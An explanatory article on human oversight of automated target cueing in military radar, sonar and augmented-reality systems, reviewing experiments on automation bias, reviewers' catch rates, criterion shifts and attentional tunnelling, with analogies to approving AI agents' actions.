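# Lessons from target cueing for human oversight of AI systems

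## What target cueing is and what the human check is meant to do

In target cueing, software marks possible military targets in a sensor image or on a list. Each mark is called a cue. A person then looks at what the software has marked and decides whether it is a target. In a weapon system, that decision can come just before an attack. Armed forces have run experiments on this since about 1980, first with radar images and later with thermal cameras and drone video.

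The same division of labour is now used outside the military. Software marks a shadow on a mammogram and a radiologist judges it. An AI coding agent, a program that carries out programming tasks largely by itself, proposes a command and a programmer approves it. The approval is a confirmation step, meaning the proposal takes effect only once a person agrees. Designers and lawmakers rely on that step to stop the machine's mistakes. It is possible to measure whether it does, and researchers have been trying to do so in target cueing for more than four decades.

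Engineers have two names for the software. *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011) uses automatic target recognition (ATR) for systems that work alone, such as the seeker that steers a missile in the last part of its flight. In aided target recognition (AiTR), the software annotates an image and a human observer makes the final decision. The boundary is loose in practice, and the textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* treats most ATR systems as aided ones because a person usually acts on the output eventually.

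### From sensor image to human decision

Most of these systems have two main parts. A detector picks out anything that looks unusual, and a classifier then throws out clutter and labels what remains. Clutter is anything that resembles a target but isn't one, such as a hot patch of ground or a gap between two trees.

*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) describes a system that the US Air Force tried out in the mid-1990s to search for a mobile Scud missile launcher. An F-15 fighter first imaged a patch of ground about 600 metres across with synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed picture from echoes collected along the flight path. A detector then scored each pixel by how strongly it stood out. Next, a clustering routine applied a threshold to the scores and grouped the remaining pixels into candidate regions. Some images yielded no regions,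 and one yielded 51.

Next, the classifier should have compared each region with known vehicles, but the developers had too little imagery to train it. Instead, the researchers ranked the regions by the detector's score and drew small boxes around the top four. They chose four because earlier studies had found that operators would not tolerate more than four false alarms in a picture. A person then looked at the picture with its boxes, pointed to the launcher and rated their confidence. In a third of these pictures, none of the four boxes contained a vehicle, which let the researchers see how bad cues affect a human observer.

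A working classifier can sort targets into coarse or fine categories. Ratches lists the levels from coarsest to finest: tracked or wheeled, tank or truck, American M1 or Soviet T-72, and the particular car whose occupants planted a bomb. Accuracy falls as the categories get finer.

The reviewer often sees less than the software processed. In an example from *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the software receives 120 frames a second at 14 bits per pixel, while the reviewer gets 30 frames a second at 8 bits, with the annotations drawn on top. The reviewer may therefore have to judge a cue on poorer evidence than the software used to produce it.

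### Why a person stayed in the decision

Developers originally aimed for full automation because they needed speed. See and colleagues note that after the 1991 Gulf War there was no evidence that US forces had destroyed a single Iraqi mobile Scud launcher, which can drive off within three to five minutes of firing. But the algorithms could not handle the variety of natural backgrounds or targets that might face any direction. Loosening the threshold to find more targets produced so many false alarms that a fully automated system would have been useless, so developers settled for cueing.

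The best public numbers come from *Automatic Target Recognition* (Dougherty, 2005), a report by a panel of the US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board. It reports that algorithms searching fine-grained radar images produced about one false alarm per square kilometre when set to find 90% of targets, and about one per fifty square kilometres when set to find 50%. With coarser images, the false-alarm rate was up to a hundred times too high to screen the output of one Global Hawk surveillance drone.

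The report also found that, at the 90% setting, the algorithms mistook half of the non-target objects for targets. For non-target vehicles of about the right size, the share was 90%, so the software would have given a civilian truck very little protection. The panel concluded that ATR could aid human judgment but not replace it, and that it was not ready to release weapons by itself.

Ratches reached much the same view six years later. The software was useful in open country but failed in medium or heavy clutter, where false alarms could become so frequent that operators switched it off. Shooting at a false alarm also gives away the shooter's position. People were still much better at telling targets from clutter, but they were slow, and a person with the software could find targets in roughly a tenth of the time it took a person alone. Ratches therefore guessed that aided recognition might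 be "the best we can hope for".

Image classifiers have improved greatly since then, but armies still build on the aided pattern. Lafontaine (2025), in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, describes US Army work on small drones for infantry squads. The drone searches an area and sends back what it detects, and the soldier chooses which detection to nominate for attack. As of August 2025, the Army had not fielded the system. Breaking Defense reports that the manufacturer BAE is putting target recognition onto Bradley fighting vehicles. Giangreco (2026), in *US Army awards $192M to Palantir, Anduril for TITAN production*, reports that in September 2026 the Army moved TITAN, a ground station that processes sensor data for targeting, from prototype to production with a $192 million award.

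Clutter also remains a concern. In April 2026 the Army asked industry for software to find mines and obstacles (DefenseScoop, *Army eyeing automated target recognition tech to detect explosive hazards, battlefield obstacles*, 2026). The software must detect them as well as trained operators do without exceeding the operators' false-alarm rate, and the clutter in the tests includes tires and frisbees. The Army also wants the software to "significantly reduce operator workload", whereas Dougherty's panel had expected that cueing might let analysts get through more images but would not lighten their work.

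### In the loop and on the loop

A system with a human in the loop does nothing until a person approves, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. US military policy classes weapons with a human in the loop as semi-autonomous and those with a human on the loop as human-supervised autonomous, as a Congressional Research Service primer (2026) explains. A weapon that selects and engages targets with no further human action leaves the person out of the loop. These categories depend on what the operator does, not on how advanced the technology is. Writers still confuse the categories, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out.

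When the operator does nothing, a system with an operator in the loop waits, while a system with an operator on the loop proceeds. The operator on the loop also needs some way to notice trouble, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this is demanding because the warning signal has to separate bad actions from merely unusual ones. An operator who comes to approve every request out of habit is still formally in the loop, but the system behaves almost as if nobody were there.

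### Hits, false alarms and the readiness to say yes

A hit is a real target that the observer calls a target, and a false alarm is a non-target that the observer calls one. Neither the hit rate nor the false alarm rate means much alone, since anyone can get a 100% hit rate by calling everything a target.

Dougherty's report gives the example of picking the boys out of a mixed group by height alone. If you call everyone over 6 feet 3 inches a boy, you find 5% of the boys and pick no girls. If you lower the cutoff to 6 feet 1 inch, you find 20% of the boys but also pick 1% of the girls. A cutoff low enough to find 99% of the boys also picks 90% of the girls. These results differ only because the cutoff changes, since the group stays the same and height remains equally useful as a clue.

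Signal detection theory, which psychologists apply to tasks of this kind, separates the quality of the clue from the position of the cut. Write H for the share of targets that the observer calls targets, and FA for the share of non-targets that the observer calls targets. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% of it lies below the point one standard deviation up, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. (See and colleagues print both formulas with the signs reversed because they count z from the other end of the curve. The results are the same.)

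The first quantity, d′, is sensitivity: how well the observer tells targets from non-targets, however ready they are to say "target". At zero the observer is guessing. The second, c, is the criterion, or how much evidence the observer wants before saying "target". Zero is neutral, and a negative value means a readier yes. Here are two invented reviewers with the same sensitivity:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
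|---|---|---|
| Targets called targets (H) | 84% | 93% |
| Non-targets called targets (FA) | 16% | 31% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Criterion (c) | 0 | −0.5 |

B sees no worse than A. B just says yes more easily, and lets through about twice as many non-targets as a result.

### How many wrong proposals get through

What should the check achieve? EDPS (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, defines effective oversight by its "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". For a confirmation step, the most direct measure of that is the number of wrong proposals that still pass:

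wrong proposals that pass = N × e × (1 − k)

N is the number of proposals, e is the share of them that are wrong, and k is the reviewer's catch rate, the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer stops. Suppose N is 1,000 and e is 10%, so 100 proposals are wrong. If k is 0.8, the reviewer stops 80 of them and 20 pass. If k is 0.1, 90 pass, and even if the reviewer approves every correct proposal, about 9% of the approved list is wrong, compared with 10% with no review at all. An organisation chart would show the same human in the loop in both cases.

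When the machine's wrong proposals are non-targets, the catch rate k is 1 − FA, where FA is the reviewer's false-alarm rate on the items the machine has marked. Reviewer A therefore has a k of 0.84 and reviewer B has a k of 0.69, although they are equally skilled. A reviewer's catch rate can fall because the images get worse or because the reviewer has become more willing to agree with the machine.

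The formula leaves out two kinds of error. It does not count correct proposals that the reviewer rejects, so someone who refuses everything gets a perfect k of 1. Of the 900 correct proposals in the example, reviewer A would reject about 144 and reviewer B about 63, which matters if the targets are missile launchers. It also does not count targets that the machine never proposed, which a reviewer who looks only at the marked items cannot find.

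System planners have sometimes simply assumed that the check works. Dougherty's panel divided a wide-area search into a "find" step and a slower "confirm" step, and for the sake of the analysis it supposed that the confirm step rejects every false detection. In the terms used here, that sets k at 1. All the cost of checking then shows up as time. If one aircraft has to stop searching whenever it confirms a detection, the area it effectively covers per hour is

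α ÷ (1 + αφT)

where α is the area it could search per hour without stopping, φ is the number of false detections per square kilometre, and T is the time each confirmation takes, in hours. The panel used 4,000 square kilometres an hour for α. With one false detection per square kilometre and one minute for each confirmation, coverage drops to about 59 square kilometres an hour, and the aircraft spends more than 98% of its time confirming. Anyone running such a system has a strong reason to shorten T, and a hurried check may well catch less.

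So k can vary for the same person, and may depend on the time and information available. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned there may be too little time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats oversight as a signal detection task in which the overseer tries to detect the machine's error. The overseer needs access to signs of that error, has to notice them and read them correctly, and then needs the authority and practical means to step in.

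Trust is harder to assess, because some trust is reasonable. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studies people who judge answers with help from an AI that they know is usually but not always right, and finds that it is hard to give them useful help. Agreeing with a machine that is usually right is a sensible habit, but it fails when the machine is wrong, and those are the cases the reviewer is there to catch.

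Rare errors may make this worse. When nearly every proposal is correct, reviewing becomes a long stretch of passive watching, which Gaube and colleagues note people do badly. Suppose a better machine cuts the share of wrong proposals from 10% to 2%, but the reviewer, who now seldom sees an error, becomes less alert, and k, the share of errors caught, falls from 0.8 to 0.1. Out of 1,000 proposals, 18 wrong ones now pass, compared with 20 before. These numbers are invented and a drop that steep may be unusual, but they show how a machine could make one-fifth as many errors and almost as many could still pass human review.

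Three terms describe problems that can arise between a reviewer and a machine. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output, or its failure to flag anything, instead of checking for oneself, so that errors go unnoticed. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists this danger among the main criticisms of human oversight. Algorithm aversion is the opposite problem, discounting a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. A liability sink is a person who bears the legal blame for a machine's error without having had the means to prevent it.

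## Radar analysts with and without machine cues

In See and colleagues' Scud-launcher experiment, the same people judged the same radar pictures with and without boxes, which makes it a fairly clean test of how cues affect judgment. Twelve observers each viewed 180 pictures twice, once with the software's four boxes drawn on them and once without. Half started with the boxes and half without. Every picture contained the launcher, a German truck that looks much like it on radar, and a communications van. Observers rated their confidence from 1 to 6. They could switch the boxes off or pick an object outside them.

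The boxes did not make the observers more accurate. With or without them, the observers found the launcher in 79% of the pictures, had a sensitivity (d′) of 1.8, and took about five and a half seconds to give a correct answer. But their confidence rose from 4.1 to 4.4 with the boxes. Most of that rise came from the hardest of the three test sites, a scatter of low bushes and small pines, where confidence went from 3.1 to 3.8 while accuracy went from 63% to 62%.

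See and colleagues counted the added confidence as a benefit, arguing that if two operators are equally accurate, the more confident one is better to have. That is reasonable for an aircrew with minutes to act. Confidence is less reassuring in someone whose job is to check a machine, because doubt often makes people look again, and observers at the pine site were wrong more than a third of the time.

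### Good boxes and bad boxes

The position of the boxes had a large effect that the averages don't show. A third of the cued pictures had boxes on the launcher and the truck, another third had them on all three vehicles, and others had no vehicle boxed.

| Boxes on the picture | Open ground | Beside a treeline | Scattered pines | All sites | Confidence (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 80% | 63% | 79% | 4.1 |
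| Four, none on a vehicle | 100% | 61% | 51% | 71% | 3.9 |
| Four, including launcher and truck | 95% | 91% | 53% | 80% | 4.7 |
| Four, including all three vehicles | 86% | 96% | 82% | 88% | 4.7 |

When every box was in the wrong place, accuracy fell to 71%, and a correct answer took 8.3 seconds on average. When all three vehicles were boxed, accuracy rose to 88%. See and colleagues concluded that an unreliable cueing system can be worse than none. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, a laboratory study of computer marks on medical images, similarly found that sensitivity was highest with correct marks, lower with no marks and lowest with incorrect ones.

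The size of the drop in the radar experiment is uncertain, because each kind of cueing appeared on a different set of pictures, whereas the 79% covers all of them. On open ground, observers found the launcher every time when no vehicle had a box, but only 86% of the time when all three vehicles had one. Correct boxes are unlikely to make a launcher that much harder to find, so the pictures probably differed in difficulty. A detector may also fail on a picture because of heavy clutter, which would make the picture harder for a person too.

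The observers don't seem to have followed the bad boxes blindly. When all four boxes were wrong, confidence was 3.9, not significantly different from the 4.1 without boxes. Confidence was a worse guide to accuracy when the boxes were partly right. With the launcher and the truck both boxed, confidence rose to 4.7, although accuracy was 80%, hardly better than without boxes. Among the pines, confidence was higher with the same kind of cueing (4.3, compared with 3.1 without boxes), but accuracy was lower (53%, compared with 63%). A box marks a spot but doesn't distinguish a launcher from a truck, so an observer who finds a vehicle inside one may feel sure that it is the launcher.

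The twelve participants, ten men and two women, were volunteers from various organisations at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. None was a radar analyst or had used radar operationally, though nine had taken part in earlier experiments with similar pictures. Trained analysts would probably recognise a launcher more often and might rely less on the boxes, or they might have learned on the job which kinds of box to ignore. The session also lasted only an hour and a half, including the briefing.

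Every picture contained a launcher, which is a bigger limit for the purposes of oversight. The observers had to locate the launcher but never had to decide whether one was present. See and colleagues therefore report no criterion (c), and their experiment cannot show whether cues make people more willing to say "target".

### How good the cues have to be

See and colleagues suspected that their software was too inaccurate to help on average. It boxed the launcher in only 67% of the pictures and added three or four false alarms to each. They reviewed cueing experiments going back to 1980 and concluded that cues help most when the software finds at least 70% of the targets with no more than four false alarms per image.

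Allowing four false alarms seems generous, given the experiments in that review. Fulkerson (1980) had observers search radar pictures for missile sites, depots, convoys and armoured battalions. The software always marked the true target, along with one, four or eight false alarms. Only the version with one false alarm was significantly better than no cues, although the difference between one and four was not significant. Observers said that more than four false alarms distracted them, but they also found too few disconcerting.

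Jauer and colleagues (1986) found a sharper limit on the benefit of cues. Operators working alone designated the right radar target with a probability of 0.67. With software cues, the probability was 0.93 when there were no false alarms, 0.90 with one false alarm per image, and 0.67 with three. The team advised designers to aim for no more than one false alarm per image.

Becker, Hayes and Gorman (1991), in *User acceptance of intelligent avionics*, asked people which systems they would find useful. Observers looked at infrared images marked up by 16 simulated systems and rated each system's tactical value out of 100. The systems found 30% to 90% of targets and produced zero to eight false alarms per picture. Only two scored above 50, and both found at least 70% of the targets with at most one false alarm per picture. A second experiment tested even lower false-alarm rates and found no further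 gain. At those rates, finding more of the targets mattered more.

Cues helped more reliably when people didn't have to search the image. In several experiments that See and colleagues review, people saw a single ship in an infrared image and chose its class from seven options, while software suggested an answer. Weisgerber and Savage (1990) found that people did better and felt more confident with the suggestions, even when only half of them were right. Adams (1991) found the largest gain when the image was badly distorted and the software was 90% accurate. The suggestions probably helped because even one that is right half the time is far more accurate than a one-in-seven guess. A wrong suggestion also doesn't direct attention to the wrong part of the image.

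Kibbe and Weisgerber (1991) repeated the ship task with time limits of two, four, six or eight seconds. The limit made no difference to accuracy. Suggestions helped significantly when they were right 70% or 90% of the time, but not when they were right half the time. The lack of a time effect suggests that quick checks need not be bad ones. But the reviewer in this task had one object, one suggestion and seven possible answers, and two seconds may be plenty for that. A reviewer who has to scan a whole landscape or look something up may need longer.

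Giving reviewers more information about a cue has mixed results. Entin, Entin and Serfaty (1996) showed people scenes of black silhouettes and let them open extra information about each marked object. A ranked list of the three closest matches helped most when the software was accurate and least when it produced many false alarms. In a follow-up, Entin and Entin (1997) found that cues again raised accuracy but decisions took about 25% longer, perhaps because people stopped to open the extra information.

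Cues can save time without changing accuracy. In *Aided Targeting System Simulation Evaluation* (De Maio and Becker, 1994), twelve Apache helicopter crew members in a simulator had to rise above cover, find vehicles and send a list of targets. When they scanned by hand, the helicopter was exposed for 258 seconds on average. When software did the scanning, they could drop back behind cover to review its detections, which cut exposure to between 37 and 61 seconds with no loss of accuracy.

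Only one of the two aided systems the aviators tried shortened the review itself. They finished their lists about 50 seconds sooner with the system that combined infrared with radar. With the other, which used infrared alone and averaged nearly 20 false alarms per scan at its loosest setting, they took as long as they did by hand. They could dismiss each false alarm quickly, but there were many. Viewing conditions were very good, and the aviators missed only 42 of 3,095 targets across all experimental conditions, which left little room for cues to improve their accuracy.

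### Expert analysts and the readier yes

*The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System* (Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 2007) supplies much of what the American experiment lacked. The subjects were twelve expert radar analysts from the Israeli Air Force. Each image held 10 to 18 objects, a mix of targets and distractors, and the analysts marked every object they took for a target. In half of the blocks, red rectangles showed the software's proposals. Before each of these blocks, the researchers told the analysts whether 80%, 50% or 33% of the rectangles were on real targets. Each of these blocks was paired with one that showed mirror images of the same pictures without rectangles.

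The table gives the group averages without and with rectangles. The last two columns show d′ and c, calculated from those averages.

| Rectangles that are right | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57.6% → 71.0% | 17.7% → 27.3% | 1.12 → 1.16 | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| 50% | 69.1% → 68.6% | 23.6% → 23.3% | 1.22 → 1.21 | 0.11 → 0.12 |
| 33% | 65.9% → 52.4% | 25.8% → 20.8% | 1.06 → 0.87 | 0.12 → 0.38 |

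In the 80% case without rectangles, z(0.576) is 0.192 and z(0.177) is −0.927, so d′ is 0.192 + 0.927 = 1.12 and c is −½(0.192 − 0.927) = 0.37. With rectangles, z(0.710) is 0.553 and z(0.273) is −0.604, so d′ is 1.16 and c is 0.03.

With the cues, the analysts found 13 more of every 100 targets, but they also marked about 10 more of every 100 distractors. They had become more willing to mark something as a target, but hardly any better at telling targets from distractors. This is a little disappointing, because a cue that is right four times in five is useful evidence, and an analyst who combined it well with the image should have told the two apart better than before.

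When the researchers told analysts that the cues were 33% reliable, the analysts became stricter about reporting targets and found fewer than they did without cues. At 50%, almost nothing changed.

Without rectangles, the analysts' criterion was 0.37 in one block and about 0.11 in the other two, though their task had not changed, so part of the shift in the 80% case may come from the images. The steady rise in the criterion with rectangles as reliability falls, from 0.03 to 0.12 to 0.38, is the better evidence.

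Setter and colleagues also print their own d′ values, which are hard to use. They calculate the change in d′ by subtracting in the opposite direction from the changes in hits and false alarms, and at 33% reliability the printed values rise with rectangles, although the group averages imply a fall. They report that reliability had no significant effect on the change in sensitivity. They also pool marked and unmarked objects, so the results don't show how often analysts caught wrong rectangles.

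### Why a readier yes makes sense and what it costs

An analyst has good reason to call an object a target more readily when a reliable machine has flagged it. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a person who wants the best expected result should use two criteria, a lax one for flagged objects and a strict one for the rest. A flag makes it more likely that the object is a target, so the person needs less evidence of their own.

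Signal detection theory also gives the best criterion for the flagged objects:

best c = ln[(wrong marks ÷ right marks) × (cost of a wrong yes ÷ cost of a wrong no)] ÷ d′

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 1.12, the figure for the Israeli analysts working alone in the 80% case, and checks 100 marks, of which 80 are right. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best criterion is ln(20 ÷ 80) ÷ 1.12, or about −1.24, which is a strong lean toward approving. The table compares this reviewer with a neutral one (c = 0) and with approving every mark without looking.

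| Out of 100 marks, 80 right and 20 wrong | Neutral reviewer | Reviewer who minimises errors | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right marks rejected | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong marks approved | 6 | 15 | 20 |
| Errors in all | 29 | 18 | 20 |
| Catch rate (k) | 71% | 25% | 0% |

Using the neutral reviewer leads to more mistakes than using no reviewer, because most of the marks are right and this reviewer rejects 23 of the right ones. Using the reviewer who minimises errors results in fewer mistakes than either option, but only because that reviewer lets through 15 of the 20 wrong marks. Anyone who added that reviewer to stop wrong marks would be unhappy with the result, even though the reviewer calculated correctly.

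That conclusion depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If wrongly approving a mark is four times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the bracket in the formula becomes (20 ÷ 80) × 4, which is 1. Its logarithm is 0, so the neutral reviewer is now the best one. Setter and colleagues advise developers to give analysts an honest figure for the system's reliability. That is sound advice, but to use the formula, the analyst also has to know how bad each kind of mistake is, and someone else usually has to decide that.

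Setter and colleagues also suggest that the software could reduce the conflict by giving an accurate confidence level for each object. Analysts could then relax their criterion only for the objects most likely to be real, and would find more targets without a matching rise in false alarms.

People do not follow the formula closely. They often move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough, which psychologists call "sluggish beta" (beta is another measure of the criterion). *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) reviews experiments in which people helped by a machine did the same. A reviewer with a good aid may therefore stay more sceptical of it than would minimise total errors, and so catch more of its mistakes. But the same review found that people gave too much weight to aids that were nearly or completely useless, and did worse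 than they could have done alone.

The worked example also assumes that the reviewer can tell wrong marks from right ones as easily as any other pair of objects. That will often be too optimistic, because the person and the software are looking at much the same image and may make the same mistake. In the Apache simulator, most of the false alarms that the aviators accepted were non-target vehicles, the objects most easily confused with live targets. De Maio and Becker found that the software's marks did not sway the aviators when an object looked nothing like a target. A human check of this kind works better for obvious mistakes, such as a mark on a cow, than for a mark on a wrecked tank that looks like a working one.

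### When a mark hints at who someone is

In the examples so far, the software proposes a target and the person judges whether it is one. But a cue can also affect a judgement that the software didn't make. Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017) tested this in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* with 28 soldiers in an immersive virtual environment. The soldiers had to spot simulated people and identify them as friendly or hostile. A detector highlighted people without labelling them. In some conditions it was more likely to highlight hostile people than friendly ones, in others the reverse, and in others it had no such bias.

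The highlighting helped soldiers detect people, especially at night, and they also told friend from enemy better when a person was highlighted. Their criterion for judging a highlighted person friend or enemy shifted with the detector's bias, so they were using the highlight alone as a hint about identity. As before, the shift was smaller than the bias justified.

If a detector mostly picks up enemies, operators can sensibly treat its mark as evidence that someone is an enemy. A designer could easily overlook this, because by design the machine only detects people and the operator identifies them. Reiner and colleagues suggest that telling operators about a detector's known bias may help them identify people. This might help operators allow for the bias, but it would also invite them to rely on it, making them more suspicious of any friendly soldier the detector highlights.

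A newer experiment gave soldiers the hint openly. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024), US soldiers judged whether a figure walking towards them in virtual reality was friend or enemy by its camouflage. The analysis covered 29 people. A plain box always surrounded the figure. In some blocks, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box also showed a running estimate of how likely the figure was to be an enemy.

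With the plain box, the soldiers were careful about calling a clearly dressed figure an enemy, which the researchers attributed to training against friendly fire. For figures that started far away, about 18% of their "enemy" calls were wrong, compared with 38% of their "friendly" calls. With the row of dots, 33% of the "enemy" calls were wrong, and the difference between the two kinds of call mostly disappeared. The estimates didn't make the soldiers more accurate overall. The margins of error are wide (6% to 34% for the 18% figure, and 20% to 47% for the 33%), so the size of the change is uncertain. Gardony and colleagues interpreted it as the soldiers trusting the display more when the figure was hard to see. If they are right, the display weakened a habit of caution that protects friendly soldiers, at the distance where figures were hardest to see.

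### Counting the wrong cues that people accept

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) measured the catch rate directly in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*. They analysed data from 36 US military personnel formally trained to search sonar images of the sea floor for threats. Software circled possible targets, and the operator had to click "accept" or "reject" for each one. The researchers modelled the software on systems already in service and kept its error rates secret.

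Rested operators found 79.4% of the targets with cues and 78.7% without. Their sensitivity didn't change either. Average performance was also unchanged in the 1997 experiment, but this study used trained operators and a more realistic task. Confidence did not rise this time. Operators were as sure of their correct detections without cues (3.6 on a five-point scale) as with them. Cues also didn't noticeably change their readiness to say "target". It was already high without the software, so there may have been less room for a shift like the one among the Israeli analysts.

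On balance, this evidence suggests that cues raise accuracy when nearly all of them are right or when the person would otherwise be guessing, and that ordinary cues often don't change it. The effect on confidence is less settled, since it appeared among volunteers and in the ship experiments but not among trained sonar operators. Cues can do the most unnoticed harm to a safeguard by shifting the criterion, because it can shift a lot while sensitivity stays the same.

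The rested sonar operators accepted about 27% of the wrong circles they saw, so they caught roughly 73%, and they rejected about 22% of the right ones. They were trained, had up to three hours for each session, and had to explicitly accept or reject every cue. The 22% figure is especially rough because each session contained only five targets of the main type.

Smith and colleagues then kept the operators awake through the night and tested them again at seven in the morning. The operators took 73 minutes instead of 103 and accepted no more wrong circles. No one searched without cues during the night, so it isn't clear whether the cues protected them from the effects of sleep loss. But their confidence in their own false alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5. In real missions, commanders use those confidence ratings to decide what to send to confirm or destroy the object.

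## Targets missed because nothing marked them

Cues can also cause attentional tunnelling, in which people look so closely at what is cued that they miss uncued objects. This error is awkward for human oversight because a reviewer may judge every marked object correctly and still miss the most important one in view.

### A nuclear device beside a tank

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, tested this with eight civilians and eight Army personnel. Each participant sat in a small room with hilly terrain projected on the walls and searched for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines. Symbols on the walls imitated a helmet-mounted display. For every tank and half of the mines, an arrow pointed towards the target and turned into a lock-on marker once the target came into view. The target soldiers never had a cue.

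One trial in ten also contained a nuclear device, which never had a cue and always lay within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The researchers told participants that reporting it took precedence over everything else, and they made it contrast with the ground more than the other targets did.

Participants found nearly all the tanks and soldiers. They found the nuclear device 72% of the time when it was near an uncued soldier, but only 53% of the time when it was near a cued tank, even though the arrow had led them almost to the device. They missed more than a quarter of the devices even without a cue nearby, probably because they rarely expected a device.

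The procedure may have enlarged that drop. Each trial ended when the participant reported one object, so "missing" the device meant reporting the tank or soldier first. Participants found cued tanks much faster than uncued soldiers, which left less time to notice the device. Some of the effect may therefore come from stopping early rather than from a narrower focus. Requiring people to keep looking after the first find might reduce misses caused by stopping early, but it would help less when someone's attention stays on the marker.

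A simple model of search shows why stopping early is a natural result of good cueing. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, use these two formulas for the average search time:

without a cue: a + nT ÷ 2

with a perfect cue: a + T

n is the number of non-targets, T is the time to inspect one, and a is the time to confirm the target and respond. People inspect about half of the objects before they reach the target without a cue, and only one object with a perfect cue. In an earlier experiment by the same group, cues cut search time from about 10 seconds to 5, which fits a = 4.6 seconds and T = 0.29 seconds.

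Cues save time that people would otherwise have spent looking at other things. In the model, someone who inspects objects in random order has an even chance of reaching any particular non-target before the target, and a perfect cue reduces that chance to zero. Real people also notice things in their peripheral vision, so Yeh and colleagues' participants still found about half of the devices near cued tanks.

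Participants also found the device more often when the symbols moved with the terrain than when they stayed at a fixed place on the display, although the difference was clear only for devices near soldiers. *Target cuing in visual search*, the journal version of this work, adds a second experiment in which a hand-held display reduced the tunnelling further.

### A cue that is wrong one time in four

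Yeh and Wickens then varied how often the cue was right in *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001). Sixteen military personnel searched for camouflaged targets from a simulated drone. Some targets had cues, which were either always right or right 75% of the time. As before, cues helped people find the targets they expected and drew attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller with the less reliable cue.

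The likely reason is that people trust a cue that has never been wrong. They have little reason to look elsewhere, and they feel finished once they find the marked object. When one cue in four is wrong, they have to examine the marked object more carefully and be ready to resume the search, which makes them more likely to come across an unmarked target.

The result suggests that tunnelling may grow as the software improves. People also relied more on reliable cues when the images were more realistic. Making cues worse on purpose would still be a mistake, because worse cues helped people less with the targets that were cued.

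People also drew too broad a conclusion from the cue's record. A cue that is always right about tanks gives no information about nuclear devices, because the system never searched for them. Setter and colleagues advise giving analysts an honest reliability figure, but that figure should also come with a list of the kinds of target it covers.

Steering the drone may also have mattered. Yeh and Wickens (2000), in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, describe what appears to be the same experiment, in which only half of the participants steered while the others watched. Steering did not directly change how much people trusted the display. But Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, found that the extra work of steering affected how well people coped with unreliable cues. Someone with several tasks may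 know that a cue is doubtful but have little attention left to check it.

### Following an arrow to the wrong object

Warden and colleagues (2023) tested what people do when a cue leads them to a lookalike. Fifty-six psychology students wore a headset that draws symbols over the real world. On each trial, they studied for five seconds a picture of an object made from toy blocks, then looked for it among 48 such objects around a room. They searched without help or with one of three cues: an arrow pointing to the object, a small map with the object highlighted, or an icon that kept the picture in view without showing where the object was.

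For half of the students, 17% of the cues were wrong. On those trials the object they were looking for was not in the room, and the arrow or map indicated another object that differed from it in two features, such as colour and shape. The right response was to select a separate block that meant "not present". The researchers had warned these students that the cues might be wrong.

| | Correct answers when the cue was right | Correct answers when the cue was wrong |
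|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% |
| Icon | 80% | 43% |

Without any cue, accuracy was 65%. The arrow was therefore the best aid when it was right and the worst when it was wrong, and the map gave almost the same results. The catch rate was about 13% with an arrow, compared with roughly 73% among the rested sonar operators in Smith and colleagues' study.

The 13% figure probably overstates the harm done by the arrow. Each student saw only two wrong arrows, so the figure represents about seven correct answers out of 56. The 65% also comes mostly from trials where the object was present. Unaided students would probably have scored lower on the trials where it was absent, because confirming that something is absent is hard and requires inspecting everything.

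Checking was also slow. Students who overrode a wrong arrow took 41 seconds on average, while those who followed it took 11. With the earlier estimates of a and T, one pass over all 48 objects should take about 19 seconds, so the students who answered correctly may have looked through them more than once. A reviewer under time pressure would find it hard to justify taking nearly four times as long, especially when five cues in six are right.

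The icon's advantage suggests that cues could be improved by showing what the target looks like. Students with the icon could compare a candidate with the picture of the real target, whereas students with the arrow had to rely on memory. The icon also made students search the room for themselves. They were slower than students with no cue but caught more of the errors.

### Experiments that found little or no tunnelling

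If a bold mark draws attention away from the rest of the scene, a fainter one might draw less. Gardony and colleagues tested this with 40 soldiers in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022). As in their 2024 experiment, the soldiers judged an approaching figure friend or enemy by its camouflage. They also had to report any civilian who appeared in a nearby window. The approaching figure had a yellow box around it, a soft yellow glow or no mark.

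The style of the mark made little difference to how well the soldiers found and classified the figure or noticed the civilian. They liked the soft glow less. With the box, they let the figure come slightly closer before deciding, to an average of 25 metres, compared with about 27 with the glow and 28 with no mark.

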